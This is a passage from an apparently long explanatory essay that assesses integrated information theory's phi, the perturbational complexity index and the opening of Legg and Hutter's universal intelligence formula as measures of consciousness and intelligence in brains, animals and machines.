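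Krohn and Ostwald had already described the problem in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), and Hanson and Walker wrote a program to measure its extent by following every tied option. In one of their examples, an AND gate and an OR gate each take input from both gates, and both gates are initially off. Three possible causes tie for the AND gate. A simplified calculation that counts only that gate's contribution gives 5/36 for one choice of cause and effect and 5/72 for another. The full calculation has 83 valid answers, including zero, but the standard software reports only 0.09.

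They then checked published results. For a three-part model of the yeast cell cycle, the published phi was also 0.09, but they found 244 valid values between 0 and 0.83. Of the ten systems they examined, only the swapping pair had a single valid value. For three of the ten, the valid values included both zero and positive numbers, so the theory did not determine whether those systems were conscious.

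Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common in larger systems, but their argument contains a counting error. They say that there are at most n² ways to distribute n units of probability among n states, with n choices for each unit. The correct limit is nⁿ, and with that figure their conclusion doesn't follow, so it is unclear how common ties would be in a system the size of a brain.

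Several researchers proposed ways to break the ties. Picking the largest or smallest tied set doesn't help when the sets are the same size. Discarding all tied sets gives the AND and OR gates a phi of zero, even though each depends on the other.

Version 4.0 has explicit rules for ties between states, between overlapping systems and between ways of dividing a system, so Hanson and Walker's counts don't carry over to it. The swapping pair has a tie of the last kind. Cutting one of its two connections loses 1 and cutting both loses 2, so the loss per connection cut is the same. The rule is to use the division with the larger total loss, which makes φₛ 2 instead of 1. But this rule doubles the score of about the simplest integrated system there is, and it is hard to see how reflecting on the experience of waking up in a bedroom could show that the rule is right.

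A warning sign for any cross-substrate metric is a universal claim that rests on a quantity which is undefined, or has several values, for the systems the claim is about. Phi is an example. Small networks of idealised logic gates meet its requirements, but human brains, whose consciousness is least in dispute, apparently do not. Temperature also has requirements, but everyday objects such as a cup of tea meet them. Critics also object to the values phi takes where it is defined, as in large grids of logic gates.

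This is a problem for using phi to compare a brain and a machine. It doesn't show that IIT is wrong about what consciousness is, since its proponents might find a better formula. Parts of the theory also don't depend on phi, such as its explanation of why visual experience feels spread out in space, which is based on the structure of grid-like networks of neurons.

### Substitutes that disagree

Neuroscientists who want to apply the idea to recordings have had to use other measures. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, noted that the 2008 measure requires discrete systems without memory, which are "unusual in biology", and proposed two replacements. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified candidate formulas by three choices, with 5, 12 and 7 options, for a total of 420 combinations. He narrowed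 these to a handful by requiring a few attractive properties.

Mediano and colleagues tested six measures on the same simple models. In the smallest, each of two units takes a new value equal to 0.4 times the sum of both current values, plus random noise. The researchers varied how much of the noise the two units shared. As the noise becomes identical, the units become copies of each other, so a good measure of integrated information should fall to zero. Only three of the six did:

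| Measure | As the units' noise becomes identical |
|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum information | Falls and becomes negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Rises without limit |
| Integrated synergy | Falls to zero |
| Decoder-based information | Falls to zero |
| Geometric information | Does not change |
| Causal density | Falls to zero |

The first is the formula from the swapping example, calculated from how often each state actually occurs instead of assuming all states are equally likely.

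The measures agreed more closely when Mediano and colleagues compared six different networks of eight units. The fully connected network ranked last on all six measures, and a one-way ring ranked first on four. But no two measures agreed consistently across all the tests. The mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all put the baths in the same order, whereas the same change can raise integrated information on some of these measures and lower it on others.

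These results mean that a finding with one measure may not hold for another, or for phi. They don't count directly against phi, because the measures describe how a system usually behaves, while phi concerns everything it could do. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (Nilsen, Juel and Marshall, 2019) noted that some substitutes had been useful in practice, but that nobody had shown they quantify the kind of integrated information the theory specifies. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has shown this for the most successful substitute, the perturbational complexity index, either.

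## What phi says about logic grids and computers, and whether that refutes it

Phi has definite values for many idealised networks of logic gates, and some of those values are hard to believe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), used them to argue that phi can't be a measure of consciousness. His argument has three premises:

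1. A measure of consciousness has to give the right answer in clear cases.
2. Simple error-correcting circuits can have a phi as large as one likes, far above any plausible value for a human brain.
3. These circuits are clearly not more conscious than people.

If all three are true, a high phi isn't enough to make something conscious. Aaronson allowed that consciousness might still require a high phi, among other things.

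He defended the first premise by pointing out that nobody can observe another system's consciousness directly, so checking clear cases is almost the only way to test a theory. He listed people as conscious, dogs and horses as somewhat less so, and rocks and the computers of the time as hardly conscious or not at all. A measure that got these cases right might deserve some trust when applied to an octopus or an AI system.

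### A circuit with a very high phi

Aaronson's first example is a system that takes a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and outputs the polynomial's values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so only the remainder after dividing by the prime counts. With four units and the prime 17, the inputs 3, 1, 0, 0 stand for 3 + x, and the outputs are 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the third input changes from 0 to 1, the polynomial becomes 3 + x + x² and every output changes, giving 5, 9, 15 and 6. CDs and DVDs use codes of this type because spreading each piece of data over many values lets a player recover it when a scratch destroys some of them.

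Aaronson used an early definition of phi, which divides the units into two groups and adds up how much each group's outputs depend on the other group's inputs. In the four-unit system, dividing the units two and two gives 16.3 bits, the most that four units with 17 possible values each can hold. Dividing them one and three gives 8.2 bits. To avoid favouring lopsided divisions, the definition selects the division with the lowest total per unit in the smaller group. But here every division gives 8.2 bits per unit, so phi could be either 8.2 or 16.3 bits.

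Aaronson broke the tie by making the outputs come in identical pairs. The new system integrates less information than the old one, but its phi is well defined and equals half the information the system holds. Phi is 8.2 bits for four units and grows as the system gets larger. Aaronson estimates that with about 10¹⁴ units, it would exceed any plausible value for a human brain.

A real logic gate connects to only a few others, so a large circuit can't link every input directly to every output. But a sparse network can still integrate information well if it forms an expander graph. Each node in an expander might have only three connections, yet any group of nodes up to a certain size connects to a noticeably larger group, so a signal from any node soon reaches the whole network. Some error-correcting codes use XOR gates wired in roughly this way. (An XOR gate with two inputs is on when exactly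 one of them is on.) Aaronson didn't calculate phi for a complete circuit of this kind, but he was confident that someone could build one with a provably large phi. To answer the objection that such circuits run only from input to output, he suggested repeatedly feeding the outputs back in as inputs.

### Tononi accepts the conscious grid

According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014), Tononi noted in his reply that the calculation used an outdated version of phi, but agreed that a large expander of XOR gates would be conscious. He added that a plain two-dimensional grid of them would be too.

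A grid is not an expander, and its phi grows much more slowly. The reason is how few connections someone has to cut to divide it in half:

| Network of 10,000 gates | Connections cut by halving it | How phi grows with the number of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | Hardly at all |
| Square grid, 100 by 100 | 100 | Roughly as the square root |
| Expander | A fixed share of all connections | Roughly in proportion |

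These growth rates apply to the kind of measure Aaronson used, but Barrett and colleagues say that a grid's phi in the current version of IIT also rises without limit as gates are added. So IIT implies that a big enough grid has more consciousness than a person, while a line of the same gates has almost none.

Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide to what is conscious, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would reject the thermometer, because they use the word "heat" to mean whatever boiling water has more of than ice. The history of thermometers mostly supports Aaronson, since people used thermoscopes to correct their sense of touch only because the two usually agreed.

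A reader of the blog, Adam McKenty, found a weakness in this analogy. People can feel heat in all sorts of objects, but each person directly experiences only their own consciousness. If we could feel heat only in an electric kettle, we might conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug. Our certainty about the grid could be a mistake of this kind. Aaronson agreed with much of this, but said that a theory has to match the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. McKenty's point is a good reason to be less sure that the grid is unconscious, but it isn't a reason to believe phi's answer.

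Tononi also argued that looking at a blank wall is a richly structured experience, because we are aware of countless locations and how they lie relative to one another. Something physical must supply that structure, he wrote, and a grid has the right form. Aaronson replied that looking at a rope is a structured experience too, yet according to IIT a line of logic gates isn't conscious.

Tononi also cited the cerebellum as evidence for the theory. It has about 69 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Its modules have few connections with each other, so its phi should be low. Aaronson asked how anyone knows that the cerebellum is unconscious, since it might have a separate consciousness that can't report anything. Neuroscientists dismiss that idea as contrary to common sense, but Tononi had told Aaronson not to rely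 on common sense about the grid.

Another reader defended Tononi on this point, arguing that removing the cerebellum does show that it isn't part of the consciousness a person reports, and that IIT is supposed to predict which parts of the brain are. That seems right, but this evidence is about which parts of a human brain belong to that consciousness, so it has little bearing on whether logic grids are conscious.

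The warning sign here is that a metric's supporters count the clear cases it gets right as evidence and treat the ones it gets wrong as discoveries. If they do this consistently, no clear case can lower their confidence in the metric.

### When to accept a strange verdict

Scientists sometimes accept strange results, such as negative absolute temperatures being hotter than positive ones. Physicists believe this because the same theory gives right answers for tea and iron bars, and because they can observe which way heat flows. Aaronson made a similar point about quantum mechanics and relativity. Both have bizarre consequences, but physicists first checked that they matched older physics in familiar situations.

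In a follow-up post the next month, Aaronson said he could accept that two systems with identical behaviour differ in consciousness if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he didn't think they had. He was responding to letters from Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a PhD on IIT under the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Griffith compared phi to the Kelvin scale, on which even the coldest thing anyone has touched contains a lot of heat. Aaronson replied that he didn't mind giving a grid a little consciousness, but that IIT was like a theory of temperature on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun and a popsicle isn't. Griffith still agreed with him that a large phi could at most be necessary for consciousness.

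This standard seems right, and phi is far from meeting it. Nobody has calculated phi for a real physical system, so it has no record of successful predictions of its own. Experiments on human brains have used proxies to test ideas that inspired phi. Even good results would support modestly surprising claims about brains more than extremely surprising claims about grids.

### Giving up the single number

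Barrett and colleagues offer another defence of IIT against the grid, arguing that a high phi doesn't simply mean more consciousness. A value of phi describes one moment, whereas a person's state of consciousness, such as being awake or in deep sleep, lasts longer and can vary in several ways. They suggest describing such a state with at least three quantities: the average phi over a period, how much the contents of experience change, and how complex the structure of the experience is.

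An inactive grid would score highly only on the first. Its gates never change state, so its experience wouldn't change either. Barrett and colleagues think IIT implies that the grid would have one experience when first assembled and no more while it stayed inactive. That experience would be of empty space, without even the passage of time. They conclude that the grid would have only a minimal form of consciousness, however large it was.

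This makes the grid much less of a problem, but it doesn't obviously deal with Aaronson's original example, an expander. The two are easy to confuse because Barrett and colleagues call the grid an "expander grid". An expander circuit that kept feeding its outputs back in would usually keep changing state, and if its wiring were irregular, it would also lack the grid's simple, repetitive structure. It could therefore score highly on all three quantities while only shuffling numbers.

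Tononi's defence keeps the claim that phi measures the quantity of consciousness, but doesn't let clear cases count against it. "The grid has more consciousness than you" then means little more than "the grid has a higher phi". Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the question of what else the amount could be. IIT's supporters surely don't mean that the grid has ten times as many experiences as a person, or that sounds seem ten times louder to it.

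Barrett and colleagues keep more of common sense, but they give up a single number for the quantity of consciousness. They say it isn't clear which aspect of experience phi captures, and they doubt that further quantities derived from IIT could cover everything of interest, including a sense of self and the capacity to suffer. Their version might still be a good theory of consciousness, but it wouldn't rank a person, an octopus and a computer on one scale unless someone decided how to weigh the quantities against each other.

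### Two networks with the same behaviour

The arguments so far depend on intuitions about which systems are conscious. In 2019 Doerig and colleagues published an objection that doesn't, known as the unfolding argument. In a recurrent network, signals can loop back to where they started, while in a feedforward network they only move forwards. IIT gives every feedforward network a phi of zero, because its first units receive nothing from the rest of the network, so cutting them off from the rest doesn't affect them.

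Suppose a device receives a series of ones and zeros and reports, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd. A recurrent circuit can store the running answer and combine it with the next digit. An unfolded version has a separate gate for each digit and passes the running answer from gate to gate. The two give identical reports as long as the series has no more digits than the unfolded version has gates.

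A recurrent network complicated enough to answer questions about what it sees can also be unfolded. The original might have a high phi and the unfolded version a phi of zero, yet both would produce exactly the same reports of experience. Since scientists judge what a system experiences from its reports and behaviour, experiments that rely on these could not show that IIT is right about the difference. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) makes the general point that the physical process supposed to produce consciousness need not go with any particular behaviour.

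Two systems can match even more closely than this. The pair of units from the previous section swap states at every step, so each affects the other. A second pair can store the same information differently. Its first unit records whether the two original units differ, and its second records the state of the first original unit. At each step, the second pair's first unit stays as it is, and its second unit flips if the first is on.

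| Swapping pair | Next state | Second pair | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Each row describes the same situation in two codes, and both pairs go through the same sequence of situations forever. But in the second pair, the second unit never affects the first, so cutting that direction loses nothing and the pair's integrated information is zero, while the swapping pair's is positive. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) proposes that any measure of consciousness should give equal values to systems that match in this way, which phi does not do.

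IIT's defenders accept these examples but reject the requirement. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that consciousness is about "being", not "doing", so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system has it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) uses similar pairs of small networks to illustrate the theory, and notes that several researchers have challenged the unfolding argument's premises on practical, methodological and philosophical grounds. One practical difficulty is size, since the unfolded version of the odd-or-even device needs another gate for every further input. An unfolded copy of a brain would have to be enormous to match the brain's behaviour for long.

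In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) propose testing IIT in healthy adult humans, whose consciousness is certain, and then extrapolating to animals and machines. They say confidence in the extrapolation should depend on how well the theory has done in humans. This is sensible, but it relies on what Koch called a bridge assumption, that a relation found in living brains also holds in other substrates. They also say that IIT's construct validity comes directly from the properties of experience, but construct validity requires evidence that the scores track consciousness, which IIT's axioms alone can't supply.

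### The same problem for rival theories

In *Falsification and consciousness*, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel show that other theories face the same difficulty as IIT. Experiments usually compare a theory's prediction, based on a person's brain state, with the person's reports. Suppose the inside of a system could change while its reports stayed the same. Unless a theory makes the same prediction for every system, it will then give different predictions for two systems with identical reports. The experimenter infers the same experience in both, so at least one prediction doesn't match that inference. Kleiner and Hoel prove that in this situation either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

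A theory can avoid this problem by tying its predictions completely to what a system can report, as behaviourism does and some versions of global workspace theory arguably do. (Global workspace theory says, roughly, that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely.) But then the theory's predictions always match the reports, so no experiment could count against it. Kleiner and Hoel's definitions leave some room between these extremes, because a system's internal workings might limit its reports without the reports fully revealing those workings.

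They also consider the proposal to test theories only in humans. They object that the behaviour of other animals would then not count as evidence, even if a complex animal acted as if in pain when a theory predicted it felt nothing. Experimenters might also be able to alter a human brain, for instance with magnetic pulses, so that a theory's prediction changes but the person's reports do not.

So the unfolding argument counts against using phi, or any rival measure, to compare a brain with a machine, without favoring another theory of consciousness over IIT. Two measures could give the same results for every human ever tested and completely different results for an unfolded copy, and nothing the copy did would show which was right. A second warning sign is therefore that no observation could show whether a metric or one of its rivals is right in the systems where people want to use it.

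### Conventional computers

Under IIT, a computer's consciousness also depends on its physical structure rather than its behaviour. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, wrote that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved as we do and ran faithful simulations of a human brain. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, designed a basic stored-program computer that could exactly simulate simple networks of on/off units and was itself made of similar units. The computer performed the same function as the network it simulated but had a different phi structure, whatever that function was.

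Under IIT, consciousness depends on how a machine's physical parts affect each other, not on the program it runs. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a typical computer would break up into many small pieces with hardly any causal structure, whether it was running a spreadsheet or a perfect simulation of someone's brain. An artificial brain whose parts affected each other as neurons do would be conscious under the theory, even if it was made of silicon.

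Judged by phi, a large grid of XOR gates would be highly conscious, but an ordinary computer simulating that grid would not. Someone could avoid this odd result by calculating phi for the program instead of the hardware, but Aaronson thinks that would be worse. The same computation can be described in terms of electrons, transistors, machine instructions or lines of code, and there is no reason to expect phi to be the same for each.

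Phi's low score for conventional computers also isn't evidence that IIT is correct. Findlay and colleagues derived that result from the theory, and someone who thinks the right computations are enough for consciousness would reject the theory because of it. Even those who accept IIT can't assume that all AI systems are unconscious. Marshall and colleagues say that what computers do doesn't make them conscious, but that researchers still have to study whether the way they are built could make any of them conscious. *AI and Consciousness* gives a more permissive reading of IIT, on which some current AI systems may already be slightly conscious and engineers could easily design others with as much consciousness as they liked.

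### Is the theory scientific?

In 2023 these arguments became a public quarrel. Two groups of theorists had agreed to test IIT against a rival in a joint experiment, and the first results were widely covered in the press. According to the magazine Forskning & Framsteg, the researcher Megan Peters was angry that reports described IIT as "leading" or "dominant" when dozens of theories exist. Her former mentor Hakwan Lau began drafting an open letter, which appeared online that September and called IIT pseudoscience. More than 100 academics eventually backed the charge. The New York Times (2025) reported the critics' argument that the experiment hadn't tested the fundamental parts of the theory.

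The dispute moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?*, IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng (2025) argued that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues answered that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact". Their *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* pointed to decades of conceptual, mathematical and experimental work, and said the attack showed a crisis in the view that consciousness is a kind of computation. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

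Many specialists don't regard IIT as a fringe theory. In a survey at the field's main conference, nearly half of respondents called it definitely or probably promising, according to Nautilus. This result reflects the theory's standing in the field but doesn't show whether anyone can test phi.

Calling IIT "pseudoscience" obscures the fact that some parts of it are much easier to test than others. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a weak version, which looks for links between integrated information and consciousness in particular experiments, from a strong version, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every system. The weak version makes predictions about sleep and anaesthesia that experiments could disprove. The brain experiments so far fit both versions, but comparing a brain with a logic grid requires the strong one.

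## The perturbational complexity index, tested in human brains

The best-known of those brain experiments use the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers can measure in a living person in about three hours. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced it for patients who may be conscious but can't show it. The index is based on the idea that distant regions of a conscious brain affect each other without all doing the same thing. To test for this, researchers give the brain a small stimulus and use PCI to measure how complex the response is.

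### From a magnetic pulse to a number

The perturbation is delivered by transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). According to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a coil held against the head carries a current of about 5,000 amperes for a few hundred microseconds. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and creates an electric field in the cortex underneath. The electric field acts on the cortex directly, so the person doesn't have to see, hear or do anything.

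Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response for 300 milliseconds after each pulse. Other brain activity obscures the response to a single pulse, so the experimenters usually give more than a hundred pulses and average the recordings. They may also play noise through earplugs to mask the click of the coil, because the click would also cause a brain response.

A computer then estimates which currents in the cortex would produce the recorded voltages. For each point in the cortex and each moment, a statistical test checks whether activity differs from what it was before the pulse. The results form a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment, containing a one where the difference is significant and a zero where it is not.

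The Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is related to the method behind zip files, then compresses the table. It reads through the digits and counts the patterns it needs, adding a new one whenever it can't copy what comes next from earlier digits. The sequence 0101010101010101 needs three patterns: a 0, a 1 and a copy of those two repeated to the end. The sequence 0001101001000101 is just as long but needs six.

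A pulse that affects only one small patch of cortex gives a table of mostly zeros, which compresses well. A pulse that makes the whole cortex switch on and off together also gives a table that compresses well, because its rows are nearly identical. The table is hard to compress only if many regions respond in different ways.

The last step corrects for the size of the table and the amount of activity in it:

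PCI = (c × log₂ L) / (L × H)

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the table and p is the fraction of entries that are ones. A large random table scores about 1. Suppose a table has 2²⁰ entries, about a million, and needs 12,000 patterns. If half the entries are ones, H is 1 and PCI is 0.23. If only a tenth are ones, H is 0.47 and PCI rises to 0.49, because the response is more varied relative to the amount of activity in it.

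### Sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury

One of Casali and colleagues' volunteers had a PCI of 0.51 while awake. During deep sleep, the same pulse caused a brief, local response, and PCI was 0.21. A much stronger pulse during sleep affected most of the cortex, but the regions responded so uniformly that PCI was only 0.23.

Altogether they analysed 208 recording sessions from 52 people:

| State | People | Range of PCI |
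|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Unresponsive ("vegetative") patients | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Patients who had regained communication | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in patients | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Minimally conscious patients do some things on purpose, such as following an object with their eyes, but can't communicate. Locked-in patients are fully aware but can move little more than their eyes.

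The ranges for awake and unconscious volunteers didn't overlap, and neither the site nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected PCI in healthy people. Light sedation with propofol gave intermediate values of 0.34 to 0.42. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.46 during REM sleep and, when woken, described a dream. A dreaming person barely responds to the outside world, so PCI matched this volunteer's experience better than their behaviour did.

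But the lowest value in a minimally conscious patient was only 0.01 above the highest in an unconscious person. Casali and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and said it needed to be repeated in a larger, independent group of patients.

### A cut-off checked against people's reports

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set a cut-off for the index using 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, during which people don't respond but often have vivid experiences.

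The researchers chose the cut-off by receiver operating characteristic analysis, which compares how many conscious cases each possible value correctly identifies with how many unconscious cases it wrongly includes. A cut-off of 0.31 classified all 150 people correctly. This is a slightly optimistic estimate of its accuracy, because the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same people.

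The researchers then applied PCI to patients who couldn't communicate. It identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%). Nine of 43 unresponsive patients also had a PCI above the cut-off. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, or PCI may have been wrong about them. We can't tell which from their scores, and the patients couldn't report whether they were conscious.

Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, tested the same cut-off in Moscow, with analysts who didn't know the patients' diagnoses. PCI was above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious and two hadn't improved. The fourth patient's outcome was unknown. The replication was good but not fully independent, because Casarotto was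 one of the two analysts.

Other methods give PCI some support. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* (2022) found that a deep-learning index correlated with PCI (0.77 to 0.89) in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) used a different complexity measure and also found simpler responses to TMS in patients with disorders of consciousness than in healthy people. PCI has an advantage over examining only the brain's resting rhythms. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found that PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient they studied, including some whose resting rhythms suggested otherwise.

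A high PCI is better evidence about a patient's consciousness than a low one. As Ziemann and colleagues explain, TMS mainly reaches the surface of the brain, and a pulse to badly damaged cortex may produce no response. Doctors therefore try several sites and use the highest score. In Moscow, half the patients could be tested at only one site, so some of the low scores might have been too low.

Some human states are still untested. *REcovery from DEXmedetomidine-Induced Unresponsiveness (REDEX)* (2025), the plan for a trial of a common sedative, notes that nobody knows how repeated sedation with the drug affects these complexity measures.

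Even so, PCI has much better evidence behind it than phi or K. People can say after waking whether they were dreaming, so their reports could have contradicted the cut-off, but in 150 people they did not. The main weakness is that reports depend on memory. Midazolam, for example, impairs memory, so a person might have had experiences under it and forgotten them. But forgetting would also have to explain the low scores in deep sleep and under two other anaesthetics.

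### Rats, brain slices and infants

Researchers have had to change the method considerably to use it in animals. Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, were the first to apply PCI to living non-human animals. They implanted a stimulating electrode in the motor cortex of rats and recorded from 16 steel screws set through the skull. They set the anaesthetic dose by checking whether a rat laid on its back tried to turn over, then raising the dose until the rat no longer reacted to a tail pinch.

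The responses were complex in awake rats and far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane, much as in people. Several features of the response that changed together under those two drugs did not change together under ketamine, and they also depended on the strength and site of the pulse. Researchers know to count the ketamine state as conscious in people because people can describe what they experienced, but rats can't give such reports.

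These experiments don't show where the cut-off should be for a rat. Arena and colleagues compared each animal awake with the same animal under anaesthesia, and that comparison doesn't require a cut-off. The cut-off of 0.31 was set using a particular coil, set of electrodes and statistical procedure, and there is no reason to expect it to hold if all of them change. Setting a new one would require already knowing which rats were conscious, a circularity that affects every new measure.

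The rat results still have some value, because rats have a cortex built much like ours and the same drugs knock them out. It is reasonable to think that a fall in PCI tracks a loss of consciousness in both species, but much less reasonable to conclude that a rat and a person with the same PCI are equally conscious.

Researchers can also calculate PCI for a slice of brain in a dish. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* (2021) describes a version in which they send a current into the slice's deeper layers and record the firing of nearby groups of neurons. They count a response only if the firing stays above a threshold for more than 50 milliseconds. This is useful for studying how circuits produce complex activity, but few people would take a slice's score as a measure of its consciousness.

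The adult cut-off might not apply to infants either. Many of their nerve fibres haven't yet acquired the insulation that speeds up signals, so a response could still be developing when the 300 milliseconds end, and a low score might reflect slow signals rather than a lack of consciousness. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* (2020) reports a test of a version that uses sounds instead of magnetic pulses. Sounds would be easier to use with a baby, but this version would need its own cut-off and would lose one of PCI's main strengths, its independence from the senses.

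### An octopus and a computer

An octopus has no cortex, and most of its neurons are in its arms. To measure its PCI, researchers would have to decide whether to stimulate the central brain or an arm, and whether to record from one or both. A low score might only mean that they chose a bad place, as happens when doctors stimulate damaged cortex.

For a computer, the push might be flipping one bit in memory, and the response might be all the bits that later differ from those in an undisturbed run. A good file-encryption program is designed so that changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, in a pattern that looks random. The pattern is the same every time, so averaging over many trials wouldn't remove it, and it hardly compresses. The program would have a PCI close to 1, while the highest value in Casali and colleagues' awake volunteers was 0.67.

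A higher PCI doesn't always mean more consciousness. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (2021) points out that a value of 1 would indicate a random or completely disconnected system, and that ordinary waking consciousness lies in the middle of the scale. This causes no trouble in people because human brains don't get near 1, but PCI also gives readings outside the range where anyone has checked it.

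Even if a machine's PCI had to fall between 0.31 and 0.67, engineers could easily design a program that met this requirement, and the limits would still come from human brains.

Researchers have calculated PCI for a brain simulated on a computer. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (2025) reports higher values in "wakefulness" than in "anaesthesia" or "non-REM sleep", with 60 runs for each simulated state. This is good evidence that the model reproduces something real about brains. According to IIT, however, a conventional computer running the model would have next to no consciousness in any of these states. PCI and phi would therefore differ greatly for the same machine, even though researchers often treat one as a stand-in for the other.

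One warning sign is when people cite evidence from one substrate as if it applied to all of them. For instance, *Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) describes PCI as a "generalizable" marker of consciousness and mentions its use in humans and animals. PCI does generalise well across sleep, several drugs and many kinds of brain injury. But only humans have been able to confirm its results, and we can infer very little from that evidence about an octopus or a computer.

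### How much PCI's success supports phi

As a proxy for phi, PCI leaves out much of IIT. Barrett and colleagues say that such proxies reflect at most two of the theory's six axioms (counting the axiom that experience exists), information and integration. PCI doesn't test, for example, whether consciousness has a definite border or whether it belongs to whichever group of neurons has the highest integrated information.

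Measuring PCI also requires only one kind of perturbation at a few places, whereas calculating phi requires a table covering every state the system could be in. Barrett and colleagues mention that PCI has been related to an earlier version of phi in small networks of logic gates, but nobody can extend that comparison to a whole brain.

Rival theories can explain the same results. Farisco and Changeux (2023) argue that PCI is compatible in principle with global workspace theory, because that theory also requires signals to travel between distant parts of the brain. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024) suggests that PCI may now suit workspace theories better than it suits IIT. Other explanations don't involve a theory of consciousness. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) uses a whole-brain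 model to show that one pattern of network dynamics can produce both complex responses to a pulse and complex activity at rest. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025) looks for the source of PCI in the brain's distance from equilibrium.

A low PCI in deep sleep is about as likely on workspace theory as on IIT, so it gives little reason to favour phi. It can still raise confidence in both theories compared with theories that predict no such change.

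IIT's supporters can fairly reply that their theory led to the discovery. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone inventing PCI without some version of IIT. IIT deserves some credit for this, because workspace theorists explained the results afterwards, and it is usually easier to fit a theory to a known result than to predict a new one.

That credit belongs mainly to the idea that consciousness requires a brain to be both integrated and varied. Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed this in 1998, six years before Tononi introduced phi. The idea is close to the weak version of IIT, which doesn't depend on phi. Crediting a proxy's success to the quantity it stands in for is another warning sign. Doctors could keep using PCI with unresponsive patients even if phi turned out to be completely wrong, because the cut-off depends on what people said when they woke up.

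## Universal intelligence and the choice of reference machine

Phi depends on how a system is built, while the best-known formula for intelligence depends only on how well a system does at tasks. Legg and Hutter proposed this formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. It expresses mathematically their summary of many informal definitions of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The unfolding argument doesn't affect their measure, because a recurrent network and an unfolded copy with the same behaviour would get the same score. The difficulty is deciding how much each task should count.

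### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π, can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, including a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the goal because dogs and many machines can't understand a goal explained in words.

An environment, μ, is a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

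K(μ) is the environment's description length (its Kolmogorov complexity), the number of bits in the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, given a suitable program. A trillion zeros have a short description because a short program can print them in a loop, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have no short description.

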